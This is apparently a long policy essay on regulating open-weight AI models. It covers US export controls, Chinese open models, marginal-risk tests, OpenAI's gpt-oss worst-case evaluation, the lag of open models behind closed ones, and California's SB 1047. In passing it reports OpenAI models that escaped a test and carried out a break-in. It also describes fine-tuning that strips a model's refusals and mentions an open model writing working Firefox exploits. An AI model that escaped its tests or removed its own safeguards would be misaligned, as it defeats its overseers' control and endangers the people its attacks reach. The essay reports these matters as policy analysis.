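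An American developer that moved abroad would still need chips, and the US government controls exports of the best ones. In November 2026, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, BIS, announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round those controls by renting chips in other countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China. For the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, the limit works out at about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. A developer computing continuously at that rate would need five months to reach 10^25 FLOP.

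The chip rule could slow Moonshot's next model even though Moonshot would never apply for an American model licence. It would not slow an American company that moved to Paris, and it does not affect weights that are already public.

Americans also cannot count on foreign open models remaining available. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites reports that the Chinese government is considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open weights. He doubts that it will stay comfortable for long with Chinese companies giving everyone powerful hacking tools whose safeguards are easy to remove. If China restricted its open models while the United States refused to license American ones, the prediction that only closed companies would remain could prove nearly true at the frontier.

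### Washington's response to Kimi K3

American officials considered restricting Chinese models before Kimi K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four attempts in 2025. Officials considered adding Chinese laboratories to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, and issuing an advisory to discourage companies from using their models. They also discussed an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. Other officials blocked all four because they feared that regulation would stifle innovation.

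Another attempt stalled in June 2026. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but that the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing.

The release of Kimi K3 revived the idea the following month. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that senior officials accused Moonshot of copying Fable by distillation, though they were careful to defend open weights in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Moonshot denied the accusation. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls the accusation technically weak. It quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought Fable 5 had come out too late to have had much influence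 on Kimi K3, which launched only five weeks after it.

Officials also floated using emergency powers over commercial transactions, banning Chinese models from government systems, sending warning letters to companies and making companies disclose their use of Chinese models. These ideas applied to models based on nationality and none was a frontier licence, so an American company could have kept publishing weights as before.

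Critics suspected that closed developers were behind the push. A single anonymous source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI laboratories or their allies approached the administration with an idea for banning open models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated such a ban, and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said he had not discussed banning Chinese open models with the administration.

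The Entity List probably would not have kept the weights out. It controls what Americans send to a foreign company, not what they download from it, and *Regulate, Don't Ban* calls the idea of using export controls on imports "puzzling". Zhipu was already on the list in July 2026, when Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI models that had escaped a test. Hugging Face had first tried closed frontier models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which Hugging Face said would usually take days.

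In August, the White House adopted a voluntary scheme under which companies could submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the scheme excluded open models and that the question of Chinese models remained unresolved. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear "a closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition.

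The advisory that officials dropped in 2025 came back in September with a different emphasis. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that three security agencies accused six Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation.

By mid-October the government had put no Chinese open-model developer on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou describes a turn towards limits on government purchasing instead. A House bill would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software that relies on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would keep a longer list of Chinese models out of the Defense Department, along with models made from them by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. Neither measure would stop an ordinary business from using Kimi K3, although Zhou expects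 companies that sell to the government to grow more cautious.

The administration was also considering a rule that would require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post (*Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*).

### Regulating the companies that use the models

In response to the problem of foreign developers, supporters of licensing argue that most people who use a large model depend on a company within the government's reach. Few organisations own enough chips to run Kimi K3, so many of its users have to rent access from a cloud provider. A law could forbid American providers from hosting an unlicensed model and American businesses from building products on it.

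*Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out that the Commerce Department already has powers over foreign technology in American supply chains. In 2024 the department used them to ban antivirus software from one Russian company, Kaspersky. In January 2025 it banned a category of technology, certain systems for internet-connected cars, from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. The department could apply either approach to AI models, by naming developers such as Moonshot or by setting technical standards that models must meet.

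Large companies would probably comply, though at some expense. DoorDash told congressional investigators that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Enforcement would be harder against smaller users. The House report notes that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Models small enough to run on a company's own computers do not need a cloud provider, and nobody can recall the copies people already have.

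A rule for American hosts would also do little about attackers elsewhere. The House report describes break-ins at several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the model ran on a machine outside the United States, the rule would not have applied.

Regulating hosts would remove one unfairness to American open developers, who would no longer compete at home with foreign developers that had skipped the licence. *Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes a system of this kind, requiring every model, open or closed, American or Chinese, to pass safety tests before entering the US market. Under the proposal, regulators could withdraw a model if later testing revealed a flaw. For open weights, that would mean removing the model from hosts and commercial products, but private copies would stay in use.

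But the better such a rule worked, the more it would protect closed companies from open competition. Foreign weights can fill the gap left by American developers only if American businesses are allowed to use them. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes standards covering security weaknesses and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, and says no Chinese model released so far would come close to passing. A frontier safety licence need not cover a model's politics, so some Chinese models might qualify. If none did, American businesses would be left with American and European open models. The House report concludes that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance businesses want.

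## Marginal risk as a test for approving open releases

A regulator deciding whether to license an open-weight model has to judge the release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that already posed by existing models and tools. For example, releasing a model that explains how to grow a harmful bacterium adds little risk if people can already find the same explanation with a search engine.

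Marginal risk entered the debate partly as an argument against licensing. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) called it "the critical question" about open models, found little evidence of it, and warned that licensing would probably disproportionately harm open developers. But a licensing authority could use marginal risk as its standard for approval and refuse only those open models that make serious harm noticeably easier.

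### Six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a six-step method, which they based on the way security specialists analyse threats to computers. Most of the 25 authors were academics, but some worked for Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla's AI company, which all have a stake in open models. One of their two worked examples was the use of AI to find flaws in software:

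1. Name the threat and the attackers. Here they range from lone hackers to governments.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had automated tools, such as programs that feed software malformed input until something breaks.
3. Establish the existing defences, such as layered security and rewards for people who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of none showing that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for flaws with an open model. They also doubted that closed developers could reliably spot such use, since defenders make the same requests.
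5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Defenders can use the same models, and they know their own systems better than an attacker does.
6. State the assumptions. The main one was that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

On those assumptions, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low. They called it considerable for their other example, fake sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image models let someone with no skill produce pictures of a particular person on an ordinary laptop. Developers of closed models could block such requests, but users of open models could easily get round any block. There were already victims, and defence looked hard.

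They also used the six steps to check seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies were not necessarily wrong, but none could show on its own that open models had increased the risk. Stanford HAI, in a summary of the framework, calls one MIT study a "cautionary tale" because it drew conclusions about open models without comparing them with closed models or web search. Two other studies that made a comparison found that language models were not significantly more helpful than the internet for finding the information needed for a biological attack.

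The framework has limits as a basis for licensing, some of which Kapoor and colleagues point out. It cannot weigh a release's benefits against its risks or account for dangers nobody has thought of. It also does not specify who must supply the evidence. In 2024, critics of open models could rarely prove that the marginal risk was high, but a developer would have found it just as hard to prove that it was low. Incomplete evidence favours release if the government must justify a restriction, but it favours refusal if the developer must justify a licence.

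### From "not at this time" to working exploits

The US government left itself the burden of justifying any restrictions. President Biden's 2023 executive order asked the Commerce Department for a report on open-weight models, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published it in July 2024. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considered restricting the most capable open models, monitoring them, or promoting openness. It concluded that the government should not restrict them "at this time" and should build the capacity to respond if specific risks appeared. The advice against restrictions covered only systems available at the time (NTIA, 2024).

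NTIA acknowledged a weakness in this plan. It warned that limits might become appropriate later, but that the evidence to justify them might appear only after models with the dangerous abilities had been released. Limits would then come too late for any of those models that were open.

In their June 2025 report for California, Bommasani and colleagues still advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, and compared AI with earlier technologies such as search engines. But they thought the evidence that models could help novices with biological and similar weapons had grown stronger even since their March draft. For example, they cited OpenAI's o3, which had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test.

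The 2024 finding on software flaws has held up less well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and the researchers had the model work backwards from such fixes to the flaws. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Although this was an experiment rather than a crime, it is no longer reasonable to assume that open models add little risk because they cannot produce such attacks.

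### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

The clearest example of a marginal-risk test for a whole release is the one OpenAI used before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

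The first question is about absolute risk. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological threats than they could get elsewhere. The second question is about marginal risk relative to other open models.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's staff attacked their own model. They assumed an adversary with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but not enough to train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals nearly to zero without reducing its other abilities. For biology, they then trained it on expert data and taught it to use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles.

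They compared the result with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of the closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High".

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how and did worse on OpenAI's other tests. It was generally the strongest open model, though often by a small margin. In tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it averaged about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. Before the hostile training and without a browser, gpt-oss scored about the same as at least one other open model on most tests. In cybersecurity, the altered gpt-oss scored below o3 throughout, and neither model could break into any of the simulated networks without hints.

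OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might slightly increase biological risk but would not significantly advance the frontier, and OpenAI published the weights.

A licensing authority could ask the same questions, but it should not accept a developer's answers without checking them. OpenAI chose the tests, the baselines and the passing mark for a product it wanted to release. However, its staff took a shortcut that counted against their own model by fine-tuning gpt-oss for harm but not its open rivals. They therefore probably overstated how much more capable of harm gpt-oss was. For a fair comparison, an authority would have to fine-tune the rivals for harm too, at considerable expense.

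The baseline also changed while OpenAI was working. SecureBio's tests included neither Kimi K2 nor Qwen3 Thinking, because both came out after it had finished. If a licence took months, the baseline would change for nearly every applicant. A developer might even gain by waiting, because each strong open model from a competitor would reduce the marginal risk of the developer's own model.

OpenAI's two answers agreed, which made the decision fairly easy. The decision is harder when a model crosses the danger threshold but an equally dangerous open model is already available. Refusing the licence would protect almost nobody, but granting it would mean the threshold was no longer binding.

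Governments can already make the necessary comparisons. CAISI, the American testing body, found that GLM-5.2, Zhipu's model from June 2026, had cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. It also found that GLM-5.2 would help develop attacks on software and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. In its full assessment, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open model in cybersecurity at its release, though well behind the strongest closed American models. A licensing authority would have needed these findings before release, along with a rule for deciding which comparison mattered.

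### Compared with what

The outcome of a marginal risk test depends heavily on the baseline, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 2% of determined amateurs would succeed at some dangerous task without AI, and that each new open model raises the figure by 2 percentage points. A regulator that compares each model with the best open one so far, and allows an increase of up to 2 points, would approve every application. After ten releases the success rate would be 22%, eleven times the rate without AI, although no single approval had allowed a rise of more than 2 points.

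The table compares the sixth of these models, which would bring the success rate to 14%, with different baselines. The figures for closed models are also invented.

| Baseline | Success rate at baseline | Change from releasing the sixth model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | +12 points |
| Best existing open model | 12% | +2 points |
| Best closed model, safeguards working | 6% | +8 points |
| Best closed model, safeguards bypassed | 20% | −6 points |

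Comparing each model with a baseline of no AI shows the accumulated increase. If the regulator allowed 10 points above that baseline, it would approve five models and refuse the sixth. But people would keep their copies of the first five, so the refusal would hold the success rate at 12%, not return it to 2%. The sixth developer would be refused because of an increase that the others had caused. This baseline is also expensive to measure. A benchmark can rank two models, but measuring how often amateurs succeed without AI requires an experiment with people.

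Comparing a model with existing open models gives the best estimate of what one release decision will change, but it also allows small increases in risk to add up over successive releases. Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of open releases could raise capabilities to high or critical levels without any clear jump.

Under an American licence, this baseline would also depend on foreign developers. Whenever Moonshot or Zhipu released a stronger open model, the marginal risk of every American licence application would fall, even though no American official had approved that release. American developers could then be fairly confident of approval for a model that matched the best Chinese open model, but a much stronger one might be refused.

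The closed baseline depends on how well safeguards work. Attackers can sometimes trick a closed model, or split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, so OpenAI used a version of o3 that did not refuse. Kapoor and colleagues likewise warn against assuming that closed models are safe. But a model that an attacker can occasionally trick, at the risk of losing the account, is less useful to them than one that never refuses. The true baseline is between the table's last two rows, and it changes whenever a closed developer improves its safeguards.

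The closed frontier also keeps advancing. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Zhipu and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends the most intensive evaluation for open models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter measures for those well below it. But a model well below the frontier can still be dangerous if the frontier is high enough. GLM-5.3 was months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity when it produced the Firefox attacks. As further protections, the framework would set a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones and have developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

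A regulator could combine a limit on each step with a fixed ceiling on ability. In the example, a ceiling of 12% would block the sixth model, however small a step it was. The ceiling would work only while every capable open developer was subject to it. Once a foreign model exceeded it, the regulator would have to raise the ceiling or keep refusing American models for very little benefit. Zhang notes that marginal-risk comparisons need shared baselines, which are often hard to establish, so agreeing on the numbers would also be difficult.

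### The lag behind closed models

Several groups have measured how far open models trail closed ones, usually by finding how long ago a closed model first reached the same score. Epoch AI tracks a general index that combines many benchmarks, and a separate one for cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) calculated the lag in days in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

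| Measured by | Date | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months, on average since January |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |

AISI found that the cyber lag, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had since shrunk. Epoch AI's later figure comes from different tests, so it does not mean that the lag has grown again. According to The Decoder, one of AISI's tests consisted of 70 tasks ranging from non-technical work to challenges for experts.

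The measured lag of open models can depend more on the choice of test than on the date of the comparison. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figure may be more accurate because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. For the same reason, a licensing authority would do well to keep its own tests secret.

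A short lag weakens the case for refusing any one open model. By Raschka's figures, Ergo was 84 days further behind than the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. If an American regulator had refused to license Ergo, anyone who wanted that general level of ability could have downloaded Kimi instead. Refusing the leading open model would achieve more, but perhaps only until the next developer caught up a few months later. General scores can miss a model's particular strength in biology or hacking, so the regulator would still have to test for those.

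The same short lag makes open models as a category more worrying. If they follow closed ones by three to seven months, any dangerous ability in a closed model will probably be available soon afterwards in a form that nobody can monitor. A regulator who waits for an open developer to apply will have little time to prepare, and refusing that one applicant will make little difference. To keep an ability out of general circulation, governments would have to agree on a limit before the first open model reached it, and apply that limit to everyone. In the statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thought China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons, since that would be in its interest too.

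Delay still has some value. In four months, software companies could use a closed model to find and repair many of the flaws that an open model would later expose. The value of a delay depends on how fast defenders can act, and the two sides of the debate over open access disagree about that.

### Attackers and defenders

The companies that signed Nvidia's July 2026 letter argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They add that open models let many teams find and fix flaws, whereas a few closed models would be single points of failure. In his reply, Amodei thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

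Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in at the company gives the signatories a good example from cybersecurity. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* contrasts this with the view of a critic, Papadatos, who calls the claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

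Zhang also doubts that open access will keep favouring defenders. An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to guard all of them and cannot use an unreliable AI tool on critical systems. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. The Firefox experiment shows how this could happen. The defenders had already found the flaw and written the fix, but the model took advantage of the days before users received it. Faster updates would help, but many organisations are slow to install them.

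Both sides may be right about different defenders. A software company with a good security team can use an open model to find and fix its own flaws the same day, while a hospital with old equipment faces the new attackers and gets few of the benefits.

A licensing authority should also measure the benefits of an open release against what is already available. If defenders can get a stronger closed model through a programme for approved organisations, as some did with Mythos 5, an open model adds less for them. It adds more for those who are not approved, who cannot send confidential data to another company, or who need a tool that its supplier cannot switch off. An authority that counted marginal risk but not marginal benefit would refuse too many open models.

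The letter's argument is harder to extend to biology, which the signatories do not mention. Amodei worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He compares that defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. A company can send a software patch to millions of machines overnight, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Giving every hospital the same model would not remove those delays.

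Amodei's fear depends on how much a model's advice helps. Kapoor and colleagues suggested in 2024 that information might not be the main obstacle to a biological attack, and that stronger controls might be possible at later steps. One such control, mentioned in the framework from Concordia and Zhipu, is to make companies that sell synthetic DNA check what customers order. The gpt-oss tests partly supported this view, since even after hostile training the model was much worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. But that was a 2025 model, and a defence that relies on AI being bad at troubleshooting may not last.

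The testing that Amodei proposed for settling such questions can measure what a model can do, but not how quickly hospitals will install updates or whether DNA suppliers will check their orders. An authority would have to estimate these defenses separately for each kind of attack, and it could reasonably accept a level of ability in cybersecurity that it would refuse in biology.

A general-purpose model contains both in the same file, so the stricter judgement would decide the application unless the developer had kept the biology out. OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss, roughly halving the amount of text from several biology datasets, and saw no substantial effect on the model's ability in biology. In their experiments, O'Brien and colleagues removed such material much more thoroughly and had more success.

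## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

The fullest argument that regulation would end open AI development concerned California's SB 1047, which would not have required a licence. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have made developers of the largest models plan for catastrophic risks, test for them and take reasonable care to prevent them. The legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

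The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to write a safety plan before training a covered model, assess the model before releasing it, and send the state attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days after release. No official would have had to approve the plan, the training or the release. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), who supported the bill, stressed in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that it had no licensing regime and relied on companies' own assessments.

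SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction to stop a release. This was a limited power to block releases, because the state would have had to make its case to a judge.

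SB 1047 at one point moved closer to licensing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis from June, described amendments that would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from a state-accredited private auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The analysis denied that the bill created a licensing regime, but the certificate would have been close to a licence, issued by an auditor instead of an official. The final version replaced it with a yearly audit, in which the auditor could criticise a developer but not delay a release.

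### How the text changed

Critics and supporters often argued about different versions of the bill. The table compares the final text with the version Wiener introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024).

| Point of dispute | February 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance at any cost | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million of computing |
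| Certification | Under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, no perjury clause |
| State body | New Frontier Model Division | Existing agency, overseen by a new nine-member board |
| Shutdown duty | All copies and derivatives held by "a person" | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Models that others fine-tune | Original developer stays responsible, however much they are changed | Responsibility passes to anyone who fine-tunes with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP costing over $10 million |

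The February version of SB 1047 threatened small developers because it covered any model that could be expected to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. As training methods improved, cheaper models would have met that description, perhaps eventually including some from universities. By June, the bill covered only models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. The final text let the state change the compute figure starting in 2027, but the dollar figure could change only with inflation.

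Before training a model, a developer could make a "positive safety determination", meaning it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, even after others modified the model. A developer that certified its reasons under penalty of perjury was then exempt from most of the bill's other duties. The California Chamber of Commerce, quoted in the committee's analysis, called this a catch-22 that would prevent developers from training frontier models at all, because nobody can test a model that does not exist. The Chamber was right that the determination made little sense before training, and the committee proposed removing it. But a developer that couldn't make the determination could still train the model if it followed the longer list of duties.

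The Frontier Model Division would have reviewed certifications, issued guidance and charged fees, but it would have had no power to refuse a model. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explains that the August amendments abolished the division and gave its main tasks to the Government Operations Agency. The board overseeing that work would have had one member from the open-source community and two academics. The amendments also removed the perjury clause.

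Legislators narrowed the shutdown duty in two stages. The February definition covered every copy in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", without specifying which person. That could include anyone who downloaded the model, so an open developer could reasonably worry that it had to be able to shut down strangers' copies. The June amendments limited the derivatives covered to those "controlled by a developer". Since the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, this seemed to exclude downloads, but the same definition also listed "a covered model" without that limit. The final text applied the limit to covered models as well.

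Responsibility for derivative models was the hardest problem. Under the February text, it always stayed with the original developer. A version in print in early June transferred it to anyone who fine-tuned a model with more than 25% of the computing used to train the original, and the committee replaced that threshold with a fixed 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The committee's staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after others had retrained it that much. They cited OpenAI's statement that its models start to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. By comparison, leaked figures, which the staff treated with caution, put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens.

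The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning costs, added in August, clearly helped academics and start-ups that build on other people's models. Anyone who spent less on fine-tuning had no duties under the bill, and no agency could lower the threshold. The change helped the company that published the original model much less, because it was still responsible for what modifications below that threshold could do.

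The final definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it excluded a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for a few dollars. This exclusion was probably a drafting mistake, and it would have given publishers little protection, because the safety plan still had to explain how the developer's tests dealt with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards, and a court could still have found that the original model materially enabled the harm.

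### The objections and the text in force

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, published the best-known objections in a Fortune commentary on 6 August 2024, nine days before the last major amendments. Li (2024) argued that the "kill switch" would devastate open-source development because people would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might delete. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the requirement did not apply to open models once they left the developer's control.

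Marcus's reading was better, but Li's had some basis. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) calls this objection "more ambiguous" than the others it examines, because the bill referred to "a covered model" without qualification. Until 15 August the bill also let a court order a developer to delete a covered model and its weights after harm or an imminent threat. Such an order could not have deleted copies on other people's computers, but it could have removed the official download that other developers relied on. The amendments limited the shutdown duty and dropped the explicit mention of deletion.

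Li's complaint about "budding coders" rests on a misreading. She wrote that the bill covered models that used a certain amount of computing power *or* cost $100 million, but by then a model had to exceed both limits. A novice programmer would have had no duties. Li acknowledged that academic models fell below the threshold, but warned that universities would come under the bill if governments invested more in public AI. That would have happened only if a single training run cost more than $100 million, the size of the National Science Foundation's whole 2026 programme for regional computing hubs.

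Her argument that students need open models to study was stronger. Researchers from seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford also signed a statement against the bill, according to the California Chamber of Commerce's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024). Their laboratories were far below the threshold, so the bill would have affected them mainly if it had led companies such as Meta to publish fewer models, and none of the amendments ruled that out.

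Before the August amendments, SB 1047 required "reasonable assurance" of a model's safety and specified that this did not mean certainty. Some critics still claimed that developers would have to prove their models safe, and a group of Caltech researchers called that degree of confidence "virtually impossible", according to Brookings. The amendments replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases.

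Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, promoted another misreading of the bill, that programmers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse. Brookings points out that perjury in California requires a person to state something they know is false, so an honest mistake about a model would not have qualified. The legislature again removed the clause that had caused the misreading.

Brookings may also be too hard on the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning whatever the training cost. Brookings attributes this claim to a misunderstanding of who counted as a developer. But before August the fine-tuning threshold had no dollar figure, and from 2027 officials could have reset its compute figure. Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have cost about $21 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, so ordinary projects were exempt at first,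 but they had no guarantee of staying exempt before the bill gained its permanent $10 million minimum.

Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that the bill's vague requirements would favour groups that could pay for lobbyists, auditors and lawyers, and would shut out open-source contributors without revenue. The $100 million threshold would have protected most such contributors, but larger open developers would still have had to guess how a court would apply "reasonable care" to published weights. Ng later thanked Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, for helping to defeat the bill. Meta had an interest in the outcome because its largest Llama model came closer to 10^26 FLOP than almost any other open model.

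### What the amendments left in place

Howard argued in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (June 2024) that the bill's failure to define "deploy" and "release" would block large open models. The final text regulated making a model available for public use, which includes publishing weights. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) took a milder position in a joint letter on 8 August. They supported responsible development but wanted changes to keep the bill from harming the open-source community.

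After the amendments, an open developer could comply with the duties to provide for shutdown and report safety incidents, because both covered only derivatives it controlled. But several other duties had no such limit. The developer had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards that would prevent any derivative from causing a critical harm. It also had to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as was reasonably possible, that people could trace a derivative's actions to that derivative. And it could not publish a model if the risk from derivatives was unreasonable.

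These duties would have mattered little for a model that could not do much harm even after hostile fine-tuning, because its developer would only have had to test it and document the results before publishing it. They might well have prevented the publication of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Brookings, while defending the bill, accepts that a jury could find it careless to release such a model without restrictions, since people could remove the safeguards from leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

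The signatories of a coalition letter on the R Street Institute's website conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but called it a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". That was a fair reading of the February coverage test, under which models as good as the best of 2024 would have stayed covered however cheap they became. It fits the final version much less well, because cheaper models would have dropped out of coverage as the price of computing fell, and harmless ones could have stayed open at any size.

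The bill's definition of harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than covered models, which is a form of marginal-risk test. If one company had already published a covered model that gave dangerous instructions, the next could not have defended itself by saying that the instructions were now public. This would have stopped small increases in risk from adding up, but it would have put later developers at a disadvantage.

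Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, thought the amendments had reduced the harm to open source but compliance would still be a significant burden. He said it was essentially impossible for open developers to track changes to their code and keep an "off switch" working. He was right about tracking, but the final bill no longer required the switch for copies outside the developer's control. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) also welcomed the amendments but found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

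These objections support part of the claim by Nobel and colleagues that SB 1047 would in practice have foreclosed open release of some frontier models. The affected models would have been those with dangerous abilities that no available safeguard could contain after a download. Brookings notes that developers may already owe a similar duty of care under ordinary negligence law, so the bill might not have changed the outcome much even for these models.

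### The supporters' case and the veto

Wiener maintained that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening people who build on open models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), he cited the $10 million figure and the limits to models "controlled by the developer" as responses to the open-source community. Both changes addressed specific complaints, but neither removed a publisher's responsibility for what others might do with its weights.

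In response to the prediction that developers would leave California, Bengio and colleagues wrote that a company could not avoid the bill by moving its headquarters, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state. They also argued that only the largest start-ups could afford a $100 million model and that the big developers had already promised to take many of the measures the bill required. In a separate commentary, Bengio (2024) argued that the bill would encourage research on AI safety.

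Newsom (2024) never mentions open source in his veto message, so the veto did not settle the dispute over open models. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and he wanted rules based on evidence about what models can do.

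These reasons have mixed implications for open developers. A law that covered small models because of their abilities could reach university biology groups that SB 1047 left alone. A law about high-risk uses would shift some of the burden from the developers that publish models to the hospitals, banks and other organisations that use them. Newsom said California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

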